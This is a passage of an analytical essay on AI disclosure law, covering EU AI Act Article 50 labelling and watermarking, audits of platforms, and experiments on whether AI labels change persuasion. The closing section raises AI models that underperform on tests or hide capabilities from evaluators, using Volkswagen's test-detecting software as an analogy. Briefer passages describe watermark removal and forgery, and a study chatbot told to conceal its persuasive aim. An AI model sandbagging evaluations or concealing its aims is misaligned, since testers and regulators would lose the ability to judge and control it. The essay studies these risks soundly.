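Article 50(3) covers *emotion recognition*, which infers feelings or intentions from biometric data such as a face or voice, and *biometric categorisation*, which uses such data to sort people into groups. Deployers must tell everyone exposed to such a system that it is operating. The European Commission's examples are a message before a computer game that records players' faces to detect their emotions, and a sign at each entrance to an exhibition that sorts visitors by age. The article doesn't require deployers to explain why they use the system, though data protection law may. Giving notice doesn't make a system lawful, and the Act bans most emotion recognition at work and in schools.

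This is the only one of the four duties that reveals a specific capability to the people it affects, and it protects bystanders as well as users. But it doesn't bind private individuals. A commuter who, for his own amusement, wore smart glasses that estimated the other passengers' moods would not be a deployer and would not have to tell them under this article.

The other duties require disclosure that something is AI or comes from AI, but not of what the system can do. The maker of a companion app can tell users that it is an AI without mentioning that it remembers every conversation or was designed to keep them talking. The guidelines don't require the notice to describe capabilities, and such a description would not be enough on its own.

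The holiday rental scenario in Rosero and colleagues' experiment shows how much this omits. The guest already knew that the cleaning robot was a machine. An "AI" label would not have told him that the robot was recording video, which was what people objected to.

Other European laws cover part of the gap. Data protection law would apply to the robot's video, and consumer law forbids companies from misleading buyers about a product's main characteristics. The AI Act also imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models, but those duties don't include notifying the person using a chatbot or standing next to a robot.

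### Labelling deepfakes and published text

The Act defines a *deepfake* as AI-generated or altered images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. A deployer has to label a deepfake so that people can see or hear the disclosure without special software. As with chatbots, the rule applies whether or not the deployer meant to deceive anyone. A realistic synthetic video of a chief executive congratulating the staff is a deepfake even if the company meant it as a friendly gesture.

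The European Commission interprets "existing" broadly. A synthetic person counts if such a person could plausibly exist, but an elephant driving a car doesn't. Advertising is harder to classify. A real car in front of an AI-generated landscape usually needs no label, while an AI-generated picture that makes a product look better than it is counts as a deepfake. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) describes labelling as a practice of classification as well as a duty to disclose. That seems right, because an advertising agency has to judge what its audience will believe is real before it knows whether it must label the ad.

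Films, satire and other evidently creative works get a lighter rule, under which the disclosure must not spoil the work. According to DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026), the deployer can adapt the notice, for example by putting it in the closing credits or exhibition notes. But creative works are also subject to the rule that people must be informed by their first exposure, which is hard to reconcile with a notice in the closing credits. The guidelines allow for the special nature of these works but don't fully resolve the conflict.

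The rule for text is narrower and covers only AI-generated or altered text that a deployer publishes to inform the public about matters such as politics, health or the economy. The text needs no label if a human has reviewed it and a person or company takes editorial responsibility for it. The review must include checking facts, not just correcting grammar. If an editor approves an article and an AI then rewrites part of it, the exception no longer applies.

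A newspaper can therefore publish an article written almost entirely by AI without telling its readers, as long as an editor is accountable for it. This rule makes sense if the main worry is false information, but less sense if readers want to know whether a person wrote what they are reading.

The largest gap concerns private individuals. Someone who makes a deepfake in a purely personal capacity and posts it on social media doesn't have to label it under Article 50, and a platform that only distributes it isn't a deployer either. French criminal law fills part of this gap. According to DLA Piper, it is an offence to share an AI-made likeness of a recognisable person, or AI-made speech attributed to them, without their permission, unless the material is plainly artificial or comes with a disclosure. This rule mainly targets concealment, since the same post is lawful if it comes with a disclosure.

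### How the marks are supposed to work

Article 50(2) requires AI-generated content to carry a *machine-readable mark*, which is a signal that software can detect, and requires a means of detecting it. Both must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. The Act doesn't prescribe a technique, and *Transparency as Architecture* (2026) argues that this creates a structural problem for compliance because text, images and sound have different technical limits.

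The European Commission exempts many edits from marking, including spelling corrections, translations, colour adjustments and blurred faces. But a summary of an article needs a mark, and so does a photo whose meaning changes when AI removes a person from it. The duty doesn't cover computer code or messages that only machines will read.

*Transparency as Architecture* also interpreted Article 50(2) as requiring a mark that humans can understand. The guidelines require only a machine-readable mark and a detector whose results people can understand. Under the guidelines, a person's first exposure is the moment she decides to check the content and consults the detector. The mark is therefore of little direct use to someone who has no suspicions. It is mainly useful to platforms and fact-checkers, who can look for marks on other people's behalf.

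#### Two layers

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) sets out how companies can meet these requirements. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it on 10 June. Signing is voluntary and isn't conclusive proof of compliance. But regulators will mainly check whether signatories follow the code, while other companies have to show that their own methods are adequate.

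The code starts from an admission that no single technique currently meets all four requirements for most content. Signatories therefore have to mark images, audio, video and text files such as PDFs in two ways:

- **Signed metadata.** The generator attaches a record to the file stating that AI made or altered the content. A digital signature lets anyone check who issued the record and whether somebody has changed it.
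- **A watermark.** The generator hides a signal in the content itself, where people can't perceive it but software can.

The code doesn't name a metadata standard, but IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, believes only C2PA meets the criteria. C2PA is an industry specification for signed records of where a file came from.

One way to watermark an image is to alter some of its pixels after it has been generated. Another is to add the watermark during generation. Many image generators start with random noise and gradually turn it into a picture, so the provider can put a known pattern into the noise and later look for traces of it in the picture. This second method needs more computing power and a special detection algorithm, according to *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025).

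Plain text, such as a chatbot's answer, can't carry metadata, so the code accepts a watermark alone. A text watermark typically slightly changes the model's choice of words to form a statistical pattern. The pattern is hard to detect in a short passage, and the code exempts text under 200 tokens (words or parts of words), or roughly 150 English words. Providers may also restrict text detectors to verified experts such as regulators, journalists and researchers, because a detector that often gives misleading results could do harm if, for example, a teacher used it on the work of a student suspected of using AI.

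#### Following one picture

Suppose someone asks a generator for a realistic photo of a flooded street in Hamburg. The generator attaches the signed record and hides a watermark in the image. A friend posts a screenshot, which is a new file without the record. A journalist checking the picture can then rely only on the watermark.

She also has to know which detector to use, since each provider may have its own. IPTC notes that fact-checkers currently have to upload a picture to one provider's tool after another. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to fix this. They could, for instance, add a public marker to the picture that shows which detector to use, or set up a shared service to check for several companies' watermarks. Detection must normally be free, although smaller providers may charge heavy users. Journalists, researchers and regulators always get free access.

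She could infer from a positive result that the picture probably came from a particular company's system, but much less from a negative one, because the picture could be real, have a damaged watermark, or come from a generator that never added one.

### Deadlines and fines

Most of Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, including to chatbots already on the market. Generative systems launched before that date had until 2 December to meet the duty to mark their output. The EU allowed this delay in the same package of amendments that postponed the rules for high-risk systems. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reported the same day that this transition period had ended. Providers don't have to mark what their systems produced before August.

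A company that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. National market surveillance authorities enforce most of the duties, while the EU's AI Office supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Anyone who believes a company has broken the rules can complain to an authority.

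There seem to have been no fines or public cases under Article 50 in the first four months, though an authority may investigate for a long time before announcing anything. Providers of older systems have hardly had time to breach the marking requirement.

Many large companies have at least promised to comply. About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July, according to the European Commission (2026), including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The Commission's list of signatories doesn't include Midjourney, which makes a popular image generator, or xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. Both companies have the same legal duties as the signatories but will have to justify their own methods to regulators. The list also includes an airline, a jeweller and several Greek news sites, so a company's presence on it is little indication of its importance to the scheme.

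### What the audits found

Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig examined 50 widely used AI image generators for their 2025 paper. They looked for machine-readable marks with a detection tool that they have since made public, and checked whether the systems put visible labels on deepfakes. Only 19 systems (38 percent) had adequate watermarking, and only 4 (8 percent) had adequate deepfake labels.

The researchers stressed that they measured practice before the law applied, not compliance with it. The 38 percent figure is a useful baseline for later audits. The 8 percent figure is harder to use, because the duty to label a deepfake falls on the deployer who publishes it. A generator without a built-in label can still comply if it marks its output invisibly. The code merely encourages providers to offer a labelling button.

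The study also notes that companies might be reluctant to mark content because their customers often want pictures with no sign of AI. But large developers have a reason to mark it, since training on other models' output can make models worse. Marks would help developers keep such material out of their training data.

The most recent evidence is *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026), an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The researchers collected 10,722 public posts by searching for keywords related to AI and to risks such as election interference, and experts examined 500 of them closely. Platforms had labeled only 33 percent of the deepfakes that the experts identified. These deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views.

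The researchers then uploaded content from ten popular AI tools to all four platforms. Although this content carried standard marks, the platforms labelled only 61 percent of the uploads. They also commonly removed the marks afterwards, so people who downloaded the content and shared it would often share an unmarked copy.

The upload test is stronger evidence than the sample of posts, because the researchers knew that the uploaded content came from AI and carried a mark. They had to judge the sampled posts by eye, and their broad definition of deepfakes could include realistic scenes made with Photoshop or taken from video games, which would carry no AI mark. Because the posts were found through keyword searches, the sample is also a poor guide to how common unlabelled deepfakes are across these platforms.

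Neither figure measures compliance with Article 50. The AI Act doesn't require a platform to label videos that other people post. The Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires very large platforms to reduce serious risks to society, may require such a platform to act on deepfakes, but labels are only one of the measures it suggests. The code of practice encourages platforms to preserve marks but doesn't oblige them to. So the AI Act requires one company to mark a picture, but the next company that handles the picture may lawfully remove the mark.

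Labelling shows signs of improvement. Rijsbosch and colleagues mention an earlier 2026 test by the publication Indicator, in which YouTube labelled about half of the AI-generated uploads, TikTok about a third and Instagram only 14 percent. In 2025, the people who posted AI content added most of the labels on it. By the 2026 audit, all four platforms applied labels automatically and accounted for a larger share of them. But the two upload tests used different AI tools and partly different platforms, so they don't show precisely how much changed.

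### Do marks survive editing?

The audit of platforms gives only part of the answer, because a platform can delete metadata but leave the watermark intact, and someone with the right detector might still find it. Platforms often strip metadata automatically to save bandwidth and protect users' privacy (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025), which is why there is a second layer, the watermark.

The code sets a demanding standard for watermarks, which should survive cropping, compression, screenshots, a change of file format, printing and scanning, and being filmed from a screen. Text watermarks should also survive paraphrasing and translation into another language and back. The European Commission qualifies all of this with the words "to the extent technically feasible", so a provider whose text watermark disappears after a paraphrase could easily argue that it still complies.

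Providers also have to consider deliberate attacks. A forger might run an image through a second AI model to remove the watermark. An attacker could also copy a watermark onto a genuine photo, such as evidence of a crime. A detector that finds every watermark but accepts copied ones would then identify the photo as AI-generated, which could make it easier to discredit.

Until there are recognised benchmarks, a signatory can rely on its own internal tests and doesn't have to involve independent experts. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) criticises Article 50 mainly for not requiring a shared test, an independent audit or a detector that the provider doesn't control. The paper warns that watermarking could become a "compliance ritual", in which companies add marks because the law requires them, but nobody else can judge whether the marks work.

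The criticism is fair, but the code gives outsiders more ways to check compliance than the Act does. Researchers are entitled to free and unlimited use of signatories' detectors, which should let them test whether marks survive standard edits and publish the results. Regulators can demand test records and access to the marking system. Whether any of this happens will depend on how much researchers and regulators want to spend on it.

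Such tests matter most for text. According to *Watermarks Without Verification*, Google deployed text watermarking in 2024, and Anthropic did so more recently and with much more public attention. OpenAI had built a text watermark but withheld it. By signing the code, OpenAI committed to watermarking longer texts unless it can show regulators an adequate alternative.

### Models that anyone can download

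The marking duty is hardest to enforce for *open-weight models*, which developers publish for others to download and run. Article 50 applies to AI *systems*, such as apps or websites, but not to the models inside them, so a developer that publishes only a model has no duties under it, although the European Commission encourages such developers to build in a watermark. A company that offers a free, open-source image app has the same duties as any other provider.

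This division makes sense when a business offers the model to the public through its own product. A firm that turns a downloaded model into a photo app becomes the provider and has to mark the pictures, whoever made the model. It can rely on the developer's watermark, but it remains responsible if that watermark is inadequate. DLA Piper describes a likely failure in which three competent suppliers each assume that another is handling the marking.

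The division works badly when there is no business between the developer and the user. A person who runs a downloaded model at home for private use doesn't have to label the results, and a regulator is unlikely to find out whether he marks them. The 2025 study found that Stability AI and Black Forest Labs used an open-source library to add watermarks in some of their models. But if the watermark is added in a separate step after the picture is finished, anyone who can edit the program can presumably remove that step.

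Meta has worked with other researchers on watermarks built into the generation process, which would be harder to remove. The code encourages developers to use this kind of watermark, but it doesn't require them to stop users from removing marks. For open-source systems, it accepts a note in the documentation advising users to leave the metadata intact. A scammer making a video can ignore that note, and a journalist who later finds no mark in the video won't know whether it came from a camera or from a model on a home computer.

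## Does telling people they face an AI change what happens to them?

Bot laws and Article 50 both assume that people can protect themselves if they know they are dealing with an AI. Researchers have tested this by telling some people they are dealing with an AI, telling others nothing or something false, and comparing how the groups behave.

The effect of disclosure depends on what people knew beforehand. In two experiments from 2019, people who would otherwise have taken a bot for a human behaved very differently when told it was a bot. In newer experiments, a plain AI label has made little or no difference to what people believe, sometimes because they had already worked out that they were talking to an AI. In one trial from 2026, a notice about what the AI was trying to do worked much better. There seems to be no trial of the repeated reminders that some states require from companion chatbots.

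### When people didn't know

Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, studied more than 6,200 customers who received scripted sales calls from either a chatbot or a human. The customers came from a financial services company, according to *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, a summary by the journal's publisher, INFORMS. Bots that didn't identify themselves sold as well as proficient staff and four times better than inexperienced staff. When the bot disclosed what it was before the conversation, the purchase rate fell by more than 79.7 percent. Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt with it and considered it less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

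The experiment measured behaviour, and its effect is far larger than any in the newer studies. But a lost sale doesn't necessarily mean that disclosure prevented harm. Disclosure saved customers money if the product didn't suit them, but if it did, they turned down something useful because they disliked machines. Luo and colleagues lean towards the second view, and they suggest that a company can reduce the damage by disclosing later. That helps sales, but the information is of little use to a customer who has already decided. The European Commission's guidelines rule this out by requiring disclosure no later than the first encounter.

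The other early experiment used the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players separately choose whether to cooperate. Both do well if both cooperate, but each can gain at the other's expense by refusing. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation* (2019), Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues had 698 people play at least 50 rounds with a human or a bot. About half received true information about their partner, and the rest received false information.

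Overall, people cooperated in 46 percent of rounds with bots and 41 percent with humans. But they cooperated less with any partner they believed was a bot. Disclosure reduced cooperation with the bots by about ten percentage points, which eliminated their advantage over humans. The bias didn't fade as people gained experience of a cooperative partner. The researchers told another 190 players that people seemed to do better when they treated the bot like a human, but this had little effect on how those players behaved.

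Knowing the truth probably left the players worse off. Those who cooperated more with bots also tended to earn more, with a correlation of 0.58. The bots' learning algorithm came to expect less from players who knew they were playing bots, which made it less likely to seek mutual cooperation. The correlation doesn't prove that distrust cost the players money, but there is no sign that the information protected them from anything.

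Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues concluded that people might prefer to let machines pass as human where this produces better results. A machine can't ask for permission without revealing what it is, so society would have to agree on a general policy in advance. The researchers compare this to orchestras that audition musicians behind a screen so that the jury can't discriminate. The jury knows why the screen is there, but someone who answers a call from a hidden bot doesn't know that anything is being hidden, which weakens the comparison. The researchers accept that hidden bots are harder to justify than blind hiring.

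Both results are old, and many more people have experience with AI today. In the sales experiment, customers with more of that experience reacted less strongly to the disclosure. The game also involved no conversation, so it can't show how disclosure affects what people think of an argument.

### Does a label weaken an argument?

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports a July 2024 experiment with 1,601 Americans. Each read a short text by OpenAI's GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some readers that an expert AI model had written the text, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing. They asked readers how much they supported the policy before and after reading, on a scale from 0 to 100.

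On average, the texts raised support by 9.74 points. Compared with no label, the AI label changed this by an estimated 0.11 points (95 percent confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). The label also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the text was or whether they intended to share it. Of those who saw the label, 94.6 percent accepted it, so disbelief doesn't explain the lack of a significant effect.

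The label described the author as an *expert* AI model. A law would not require such a flattering description, and a plainer label might have had a larger effect. The texts also relied on evidence, and Gallegos and colleagues suggest that readers can find evidence credible whoever presents it. They expect labels to matter more if AI starts to write in a more personal style. This seems likely, since a story about the author's sick mother is less moving once the reader knows that an AI made it up.

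Earlier studies disagreed about whether labels matter. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they believed an AI had written them. In another, people thought less of the source's competence after learning it was an AI, but they rated its advice just as highly and were just as willing to use it. These findings are compatible, because someone can think poorly of a source and still take its advice. Studies that only ask people what they think of an AI may therefore exaggerate how much a label protects them.

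Some evidence suggests that a label can even make people easier to persuade. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which Tomaino and Jung had people discuss questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to another person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, people had described an AI's opinions as fixed, and the researchers think participants saw little point in trying to change them.

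Another set of experiments found something similar for political messages, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* When people thought an AI had presented the other side's position, they were more receptive to it and felt less hostile towards that side. This openness may be good for political debate, but it would also help a chatbot sell bad investments.

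The size of this effect is unclear. Tomaino's account gives no effect sizes. In Gallegos and colleagues' experiment, written messages worked slightly less well with an AI label than with a human one, but the difference wasn't significant. The effect may depend on conversation, since people can't argue back when they read a written message.

### Identity and intent

The closest test of the European rule took place in the last week of July 2026, just before Article 50 began to apply. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 adults in the UK talk to a chatbot that a campaign was supposedly using to promote a policy. There were 60 policies, chosen because AI had shifted opinion on them in an earlier study. The chatbot had instructions to persuade people with facts and evidence and not to reveal this aim. It behaved identically for everyone,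 but the researchers divided the participants into three groups:

- People in the first group saw no disclosure. Their support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100.
- People in the second group saw an AI label before the chat and a banner throughout it. Their support rose by 13.1 points.
- People in the third group saw the same label, plus a notice that quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim. Their support rose by 6.3 points.

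The AI label therefore made no measurable difference, while the notice about intent halved the effect. The researchers had planned a test for the absence of an effect, so they could rule out a change of more than 3.7 points from the label in either direction. Nearly everyone who saw the label remembered it afterwards, so its size and position weren't the problem.

The likely reason is that participants already knew they were talking to an AI. Between 98 and 99 percent of participants in every group, including those who saw no label, said they had talked to an AI chatbot. The experiment therefore can't show how a label affects someone who believes she is talking to a human, such as the customer who bought running shoes from Emma. However, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did test the label where most people will see one, on products that everyone knows to be chatbots.

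*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) may help explain why the notice about intent worked. In experiments with 6,923 people, AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the humans they were compared with, who included professional canvassers and championship debaters. The AI's advantage seemed to come from supplying more information faster. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI that had to respond at human speed and length. A fact is just as true when a machine supplies it, so people have little reason to discount information because it comes from an AI. If they learn that the AI was instructed to argue for one side, however, they have a reason to ask which facts it left out.

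The participants' answers fit this explanation. People who saw the notice reported arguing more against the chatbot, rated the conversation as more manipulative and felt colder towards the chatbot, but they weren't significantly angrier. But the researchers measured these reactions after the change in opinion, so they can't show that the extra arguing caused the smaller effect.

The notice left about half of the persuasive effect in place, and it may become less effective as people get used to it. The researchers quoted the chatbot's instructions accurately, but a real campaign would write its own notice and might describe the chatbot as "sharing information about local housing". Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want such disclosures to be binding and open to audits. They point to the EU's rules on political advertising as a model. Those rules don't cover chatbots, but they require advertisers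 to name the sponsor and, if they use personal data to target people, to explain how they chose them.

A correction is even more specific, because it tells people which claim was false, so they don't have to guess what to distrust. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with an AI that argued either for or against it. The AI could raise belief substantially as well as lower it, but later corrections reversed the increase. However, whoever writes a correction has to know what the AI claimed, and outsiders rarely see private chats.

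### Hidden persuasion and open persuasion

If concealment is what makes AI persuasion dangerous, hidden persuasion should work better than the open kind. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, compared the two in an unusually realistic experiment. They built their own chatbot app, recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, and let them get used to it for four weeks. They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for another eight weeks:

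- For one group, the chatbot secretly argued against each person's view on universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. A universal basic income is a regular payment from the government to everyone.
- Another group used the same chatbot without the secret instruction.
- The third group also used the ordinary chatbot, but at the end they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

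Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36, roughly ten times as much. In a later analysis, the researchers treated one survey question as a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month. The hidden campaign would have shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The hidden campaign's effect on the vote could easily be zero, because its confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7.

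The hidden campaign was weak partly because the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It mentioned the subject in only about 3.4 percent of the group's conversations, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the app, and four in ten people in the group never encountered it. Even among those who did encounter the chatbot's arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. The hidden arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words on basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open campaign.

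The result from the open conversation is more troubling for disclosure laws. People rated that chatbot as much more likely to be trying to persuade them than one that discussed autumn, but they changed their minds anyway. Noticing an attempt at persuasion isn't enough to resist it. This is consistent with Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's result, because their participants read the chatbot's instructions before it began to argue, and many of them still changed their minds.

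The experiment doesn't show that concealment is harmless, because it compared a few scattered remarks with a sustained argument, and the two differed in much more than secrecy. All the participants also knew they were using a chatbot and taking part in a study. To measure the effect of disclosure, the researchers would have had to tell half of the secretly persuaded group about the chatbot's instruction. The experiment does show that a company with a popular chatbot can't easily change minds on a political issue unnoticed. Even with this restrained instruction, people rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it. Velez and colleagues point out that a company could argue more often or more forcefully, but people would then be more likely to notice.

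### Users who already know

People who download a companion app know that it is software, so they learn nothing new from a reminder that the companion is an AI. Lawmakers who require such reminders must hope the reminders work in some other way, perhaps by interrupting a long session or making the relationship feel less real.

The closest test is a study of advice on personal conflicts. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a dispute from their own lives with a *sycophantic* chatbot, meaning one that flatters its users and agrees with them even when they are wrong. The researchers had instructed it to treat whatever the person had done as reasonable. Some participants saw no banner, while others saw one of three banners throughout the conversation. The first stated that the chatbot was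 an AI and not human. The second stated that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. The third repeated the second's warning and added that such agreement had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

The plain AI banner had no detectable effect on any measure. The two warnings about flattery reduced people's trust in the chatbot and their willingness to use it again by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But people who saw the warnings were about as sure they had been in the right, and about as willing to apologise or make amends, as people who saw no banner.

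These warnings may have done a little more than the paper's title suggests. The researchers decided beforehand that an effect below 0.15 standard deviations would be too small to matter. The confidence intervals for both warnings' effects on people's belief that they were in the right extended to about 0.2, so the experiment can't rule out a modest benefit. The researchers also measured intentions straight after one conversation and didn't check whether participants later apologised.

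The warning about flattery had little effect, although the notice about a campaign's intent had a large one. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a general warning doesn't feel personally relevant, since people readily accept that flattery works on others. The campaign notice was much more specific because it named the position the chatbot would defend. The campaign chatbot also tried to change people's opinions, which they could resist by holding on to them, while the flattering chatbot told people that they had behaved well, which most would like to believe.

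In a February 2026 opinion paper, researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that reminders could do harm. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, Laestadius considers it a mistake to expect mandatory reminders to offer much protection to users who deliberately seek out a chatbot to talk to. Someone who turns to a chatbot because they have nobody else may find it distressing to hear regularly that their only companion isn't real.

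The radio station WUWM reports a second worry, that people may confide more in a chatbot when they remember it isn't a person, because it won't be shocked or gossip about them at work. But the law doesn't protect these conversations as it does those with a doctor or lawyer, so a reminder meant to make users careful could make them less careful.

Both arguments are plausible, but neither is supported by a trial. The two researchers still think reminders can be useful in some contexts, and they want research on the wording of reminders and their effect on emotional dependence, according to Michigan State University (2026), where Campos-Castillo works.

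Existing trials of companion chatbots don't test the effect of telling people they are talking to an AI. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), researchers assigned people to either chat with the companion app Replika or play word games for three weeks. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a trial of this kind with 183 participants, in which the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships. People who wanted more social contact saw the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it as more human reported larger effects on their dealings with other people. A reminder that the chatbot is an AI might reduce those effects if it made the chatbot seem less human, but the effects could be good as well as bad.

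A proper test would randomly assign regular users of a companion app to get a reminder every few hours or none at all, then track their loneliness, distress and hours of use for months. It would need to include isolated people, because the laws are meant to help them and Laestadius and Campos-Castillo worry about them most. Until someone runs such a trial, lawmakers who require frequent reminders are guessing about both the benefit and the risk.

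### Too many labels, or none

A label that appears on everything may stop meaning much. Experiments on AI labels usually test a single session, so they can't show what happens after a person has seen the same banner five hundred times. One hint is that 29.5 percent of the people who saw no label in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's data falsely remembered seeing one. They may expect a chatbot to have a label and no longer look for it, or they may have inferred there was a label from knowing they had talked to an AI.

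Missing labels can also mislead people, who may conclude that unlabelled content comes from a human. When Gallegos and colleagues gave readers no information about the author, 39 percent believed that a human had written the AI's text, 31 percent guessed that an AI had, and the rest were unsure. These readers weren't relying on a labelling system, but if a law led them to expect labels on AI-generated content, more of them might take a missing label as a sign of human authorship. That would be a mistake as long as platforms label only a minority of deepfakes, as the September 2026 audit found. Other people's compliance with the law would then make a forger's unlabelled content more believable.

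How much a wrong guess about the source matters depends on what readers conclude from it. The texts in Gallegos and colleagues' study were equally persuasive with and without a label, so a wrong guess about the author did little damage. A fake photograph can do more, because people who believe that a camera took it will also believe that the event happened.

### What disclosure does to the company

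One objection applies to disclosure laws in general. Legislatures can pass them easily, and companies can comply with a sentence that customers skip or don't understand. The problem then seems to have been dealt with, while the companies carry on as before.

The experiments support this argument's conclusion but not its usual explanation. Participants read, understood and believed the labels. The labels failed because knowing that they faced an AI didn't help people judge what it told them. Making the label bigger or simpler, the usual remedy for unread notices, would therefore achieve little.

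The main reply is that disclosure can work by changing what the company does, even if readers act the same. A company that has to disclose an embarrassing practice may prefer to stop it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found some support for this. People who saw the chatbot's instructions considered the campaign's methods less acceptable and wanted stronger penalties for it, by about a third of a point on each scale. The plain AI label produced no such reaction. A campaign that had to display the instruction "do not reveal your goal" would probably delete the instruction.

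Most experiments could easily miss this effect because they keep the chatbot's behaviour fixed and measure only the person. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) similarly complain that most research on AI persuasion measures changes of opinion but not whether people consider the practice legitimate. A better study would compare how companies design their chatbots before and after a disclosure law.

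The sales experiment suggests that a firm could lose about four in five sales by telling customers at the start of a call that they are talking to an AI. Some firms would respond by going back to human sales staff, but others would delay the disclosure, mumble it or leave it out, and customers who didn't realize they had talked to an AI would have no reason to complain. A disclosure that costs a company more is more likely to change its conduct, but regulators also have to check more carefully that the company makes it.

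### When a notice helps

A notice has to contain something the person doesn't already know. The opening line of a sales call did in 2019, and so did the campaign chatbot's instructions in 2026, but an AI label on a well-known chatbot usually doesn't. To help users of such chatbots, lawmakers would do better to require disclosure of something hidden, such as whose interests the chatbot serves or what it is instructed to promote. On phone calls and anonymous accounts, where a voice or a message can pass as human, people may still not know that an AI is involved unless they are told.

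The notice also has to arrive before the person decides. A customer who learns after paying that the adviser was a bot can complain, but she can't weigh the advice differently. Timing is harder to judge for companion chatbots because users become attached gradually. A notice on the first day comes before any relationship has formed, and one after six months may only upset the user.

Finally, people need to be able to act on the information. People on a sales call could decline to buy, and people facing the campaign chatbot could argue with it or discount what it told them. The players in the cooperation game could also act on what they knew, but they mostly used it to make a worse choice, so a notice may need to explain what the fact means for them. Even that might not help, since the advice to treat the bot like a human changed nothing. California's AB 1609 goes further than a notice by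 requiring large companies to connect customers to a human on request. When a companion app reminds users that they are talking to an AI, they can do little except close the app, and those with nobody else to talk to have the least reason to do that.

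## Can disclosure law reach capabilities hidden from testers and regulators?

Notices like these are for people who use or encounter an AI system. The people who test a system before its release, however, need to know the most it can do. If they underestimate it, the developer may release it with too few safeguards, and no label on the finished product will reveal the mistake.

Disclosure law can deal with a developer that lies about what its model can do. It is much weaker when nobody has discovered a capability, or when a model does worse on a test than it could, because the developer's statements may then be honest but wrong. Emissions law handles a similar problem without relying on honesty, by banning designs that make a car's emission controls work less well on the road than in a test. Regulators don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. But emissions law depends on a pollution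 limit, and anyone with the right instruments can check whether a car meets it. AI has nothing comparable.

### What counts as a defeat device

The American definition starts from a broad category, the auxiliary emission control device. According to ICCT (2016), a briefing by the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, this is any element of a car's design that senses a condition such as temperature, speed or gear in order to switch or adjust any part of the emission controls. Software that cleans the exhaust less thoroughly while the engine is cold would be an example.

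A device is a defeat device if it makes a vehicle's emission controls less effective in conditions that drivers can reasonably expect in normal use, unless an exception applies. Current US federal rules for heavy vehicles (eCFR) make an exception for conditions that the official test already substantially includes. The exception makes sense because the laboratory would measure the extra pollution during the test.

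The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 715/2007* (2007) puts nearly the same words into a single definition. It prohibits defeat devices, with exceptions such as protecting the engine from damage. Neither definition mentions an intent to deceive, which California's 2018 bot law requires.

US and EU law differed mainly in what carmakers had to declare. In a second briefing, ICCT (2016) explains that US law required them to disclose every auxiliary device, harmless or not, so a company couldn't decide for itself that a piece of software wasn't a defeat device and leave it off the list. The EU's 2007 definition of a defeat device wasn't tied to a list of declared devices, which gave carmakers more room to make that decision alone.

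### How Volkswagen's software recognised a test

An official emissions test takes place indoors. The car's wheels turn on rollers while a driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds, and instruments analyse the exhaust. Volkswagen's diesel cars could tell this apart from real driving, roughly as follows:

1. The software monitored the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure.
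2. It checked whether these readings fitted the official test. On rollers, for instance, the wheels turn quickly but nobody steers.
3. If the readings fitted, the software ran the emission controls fully.
4. If they didn't, it made the controls less effective.

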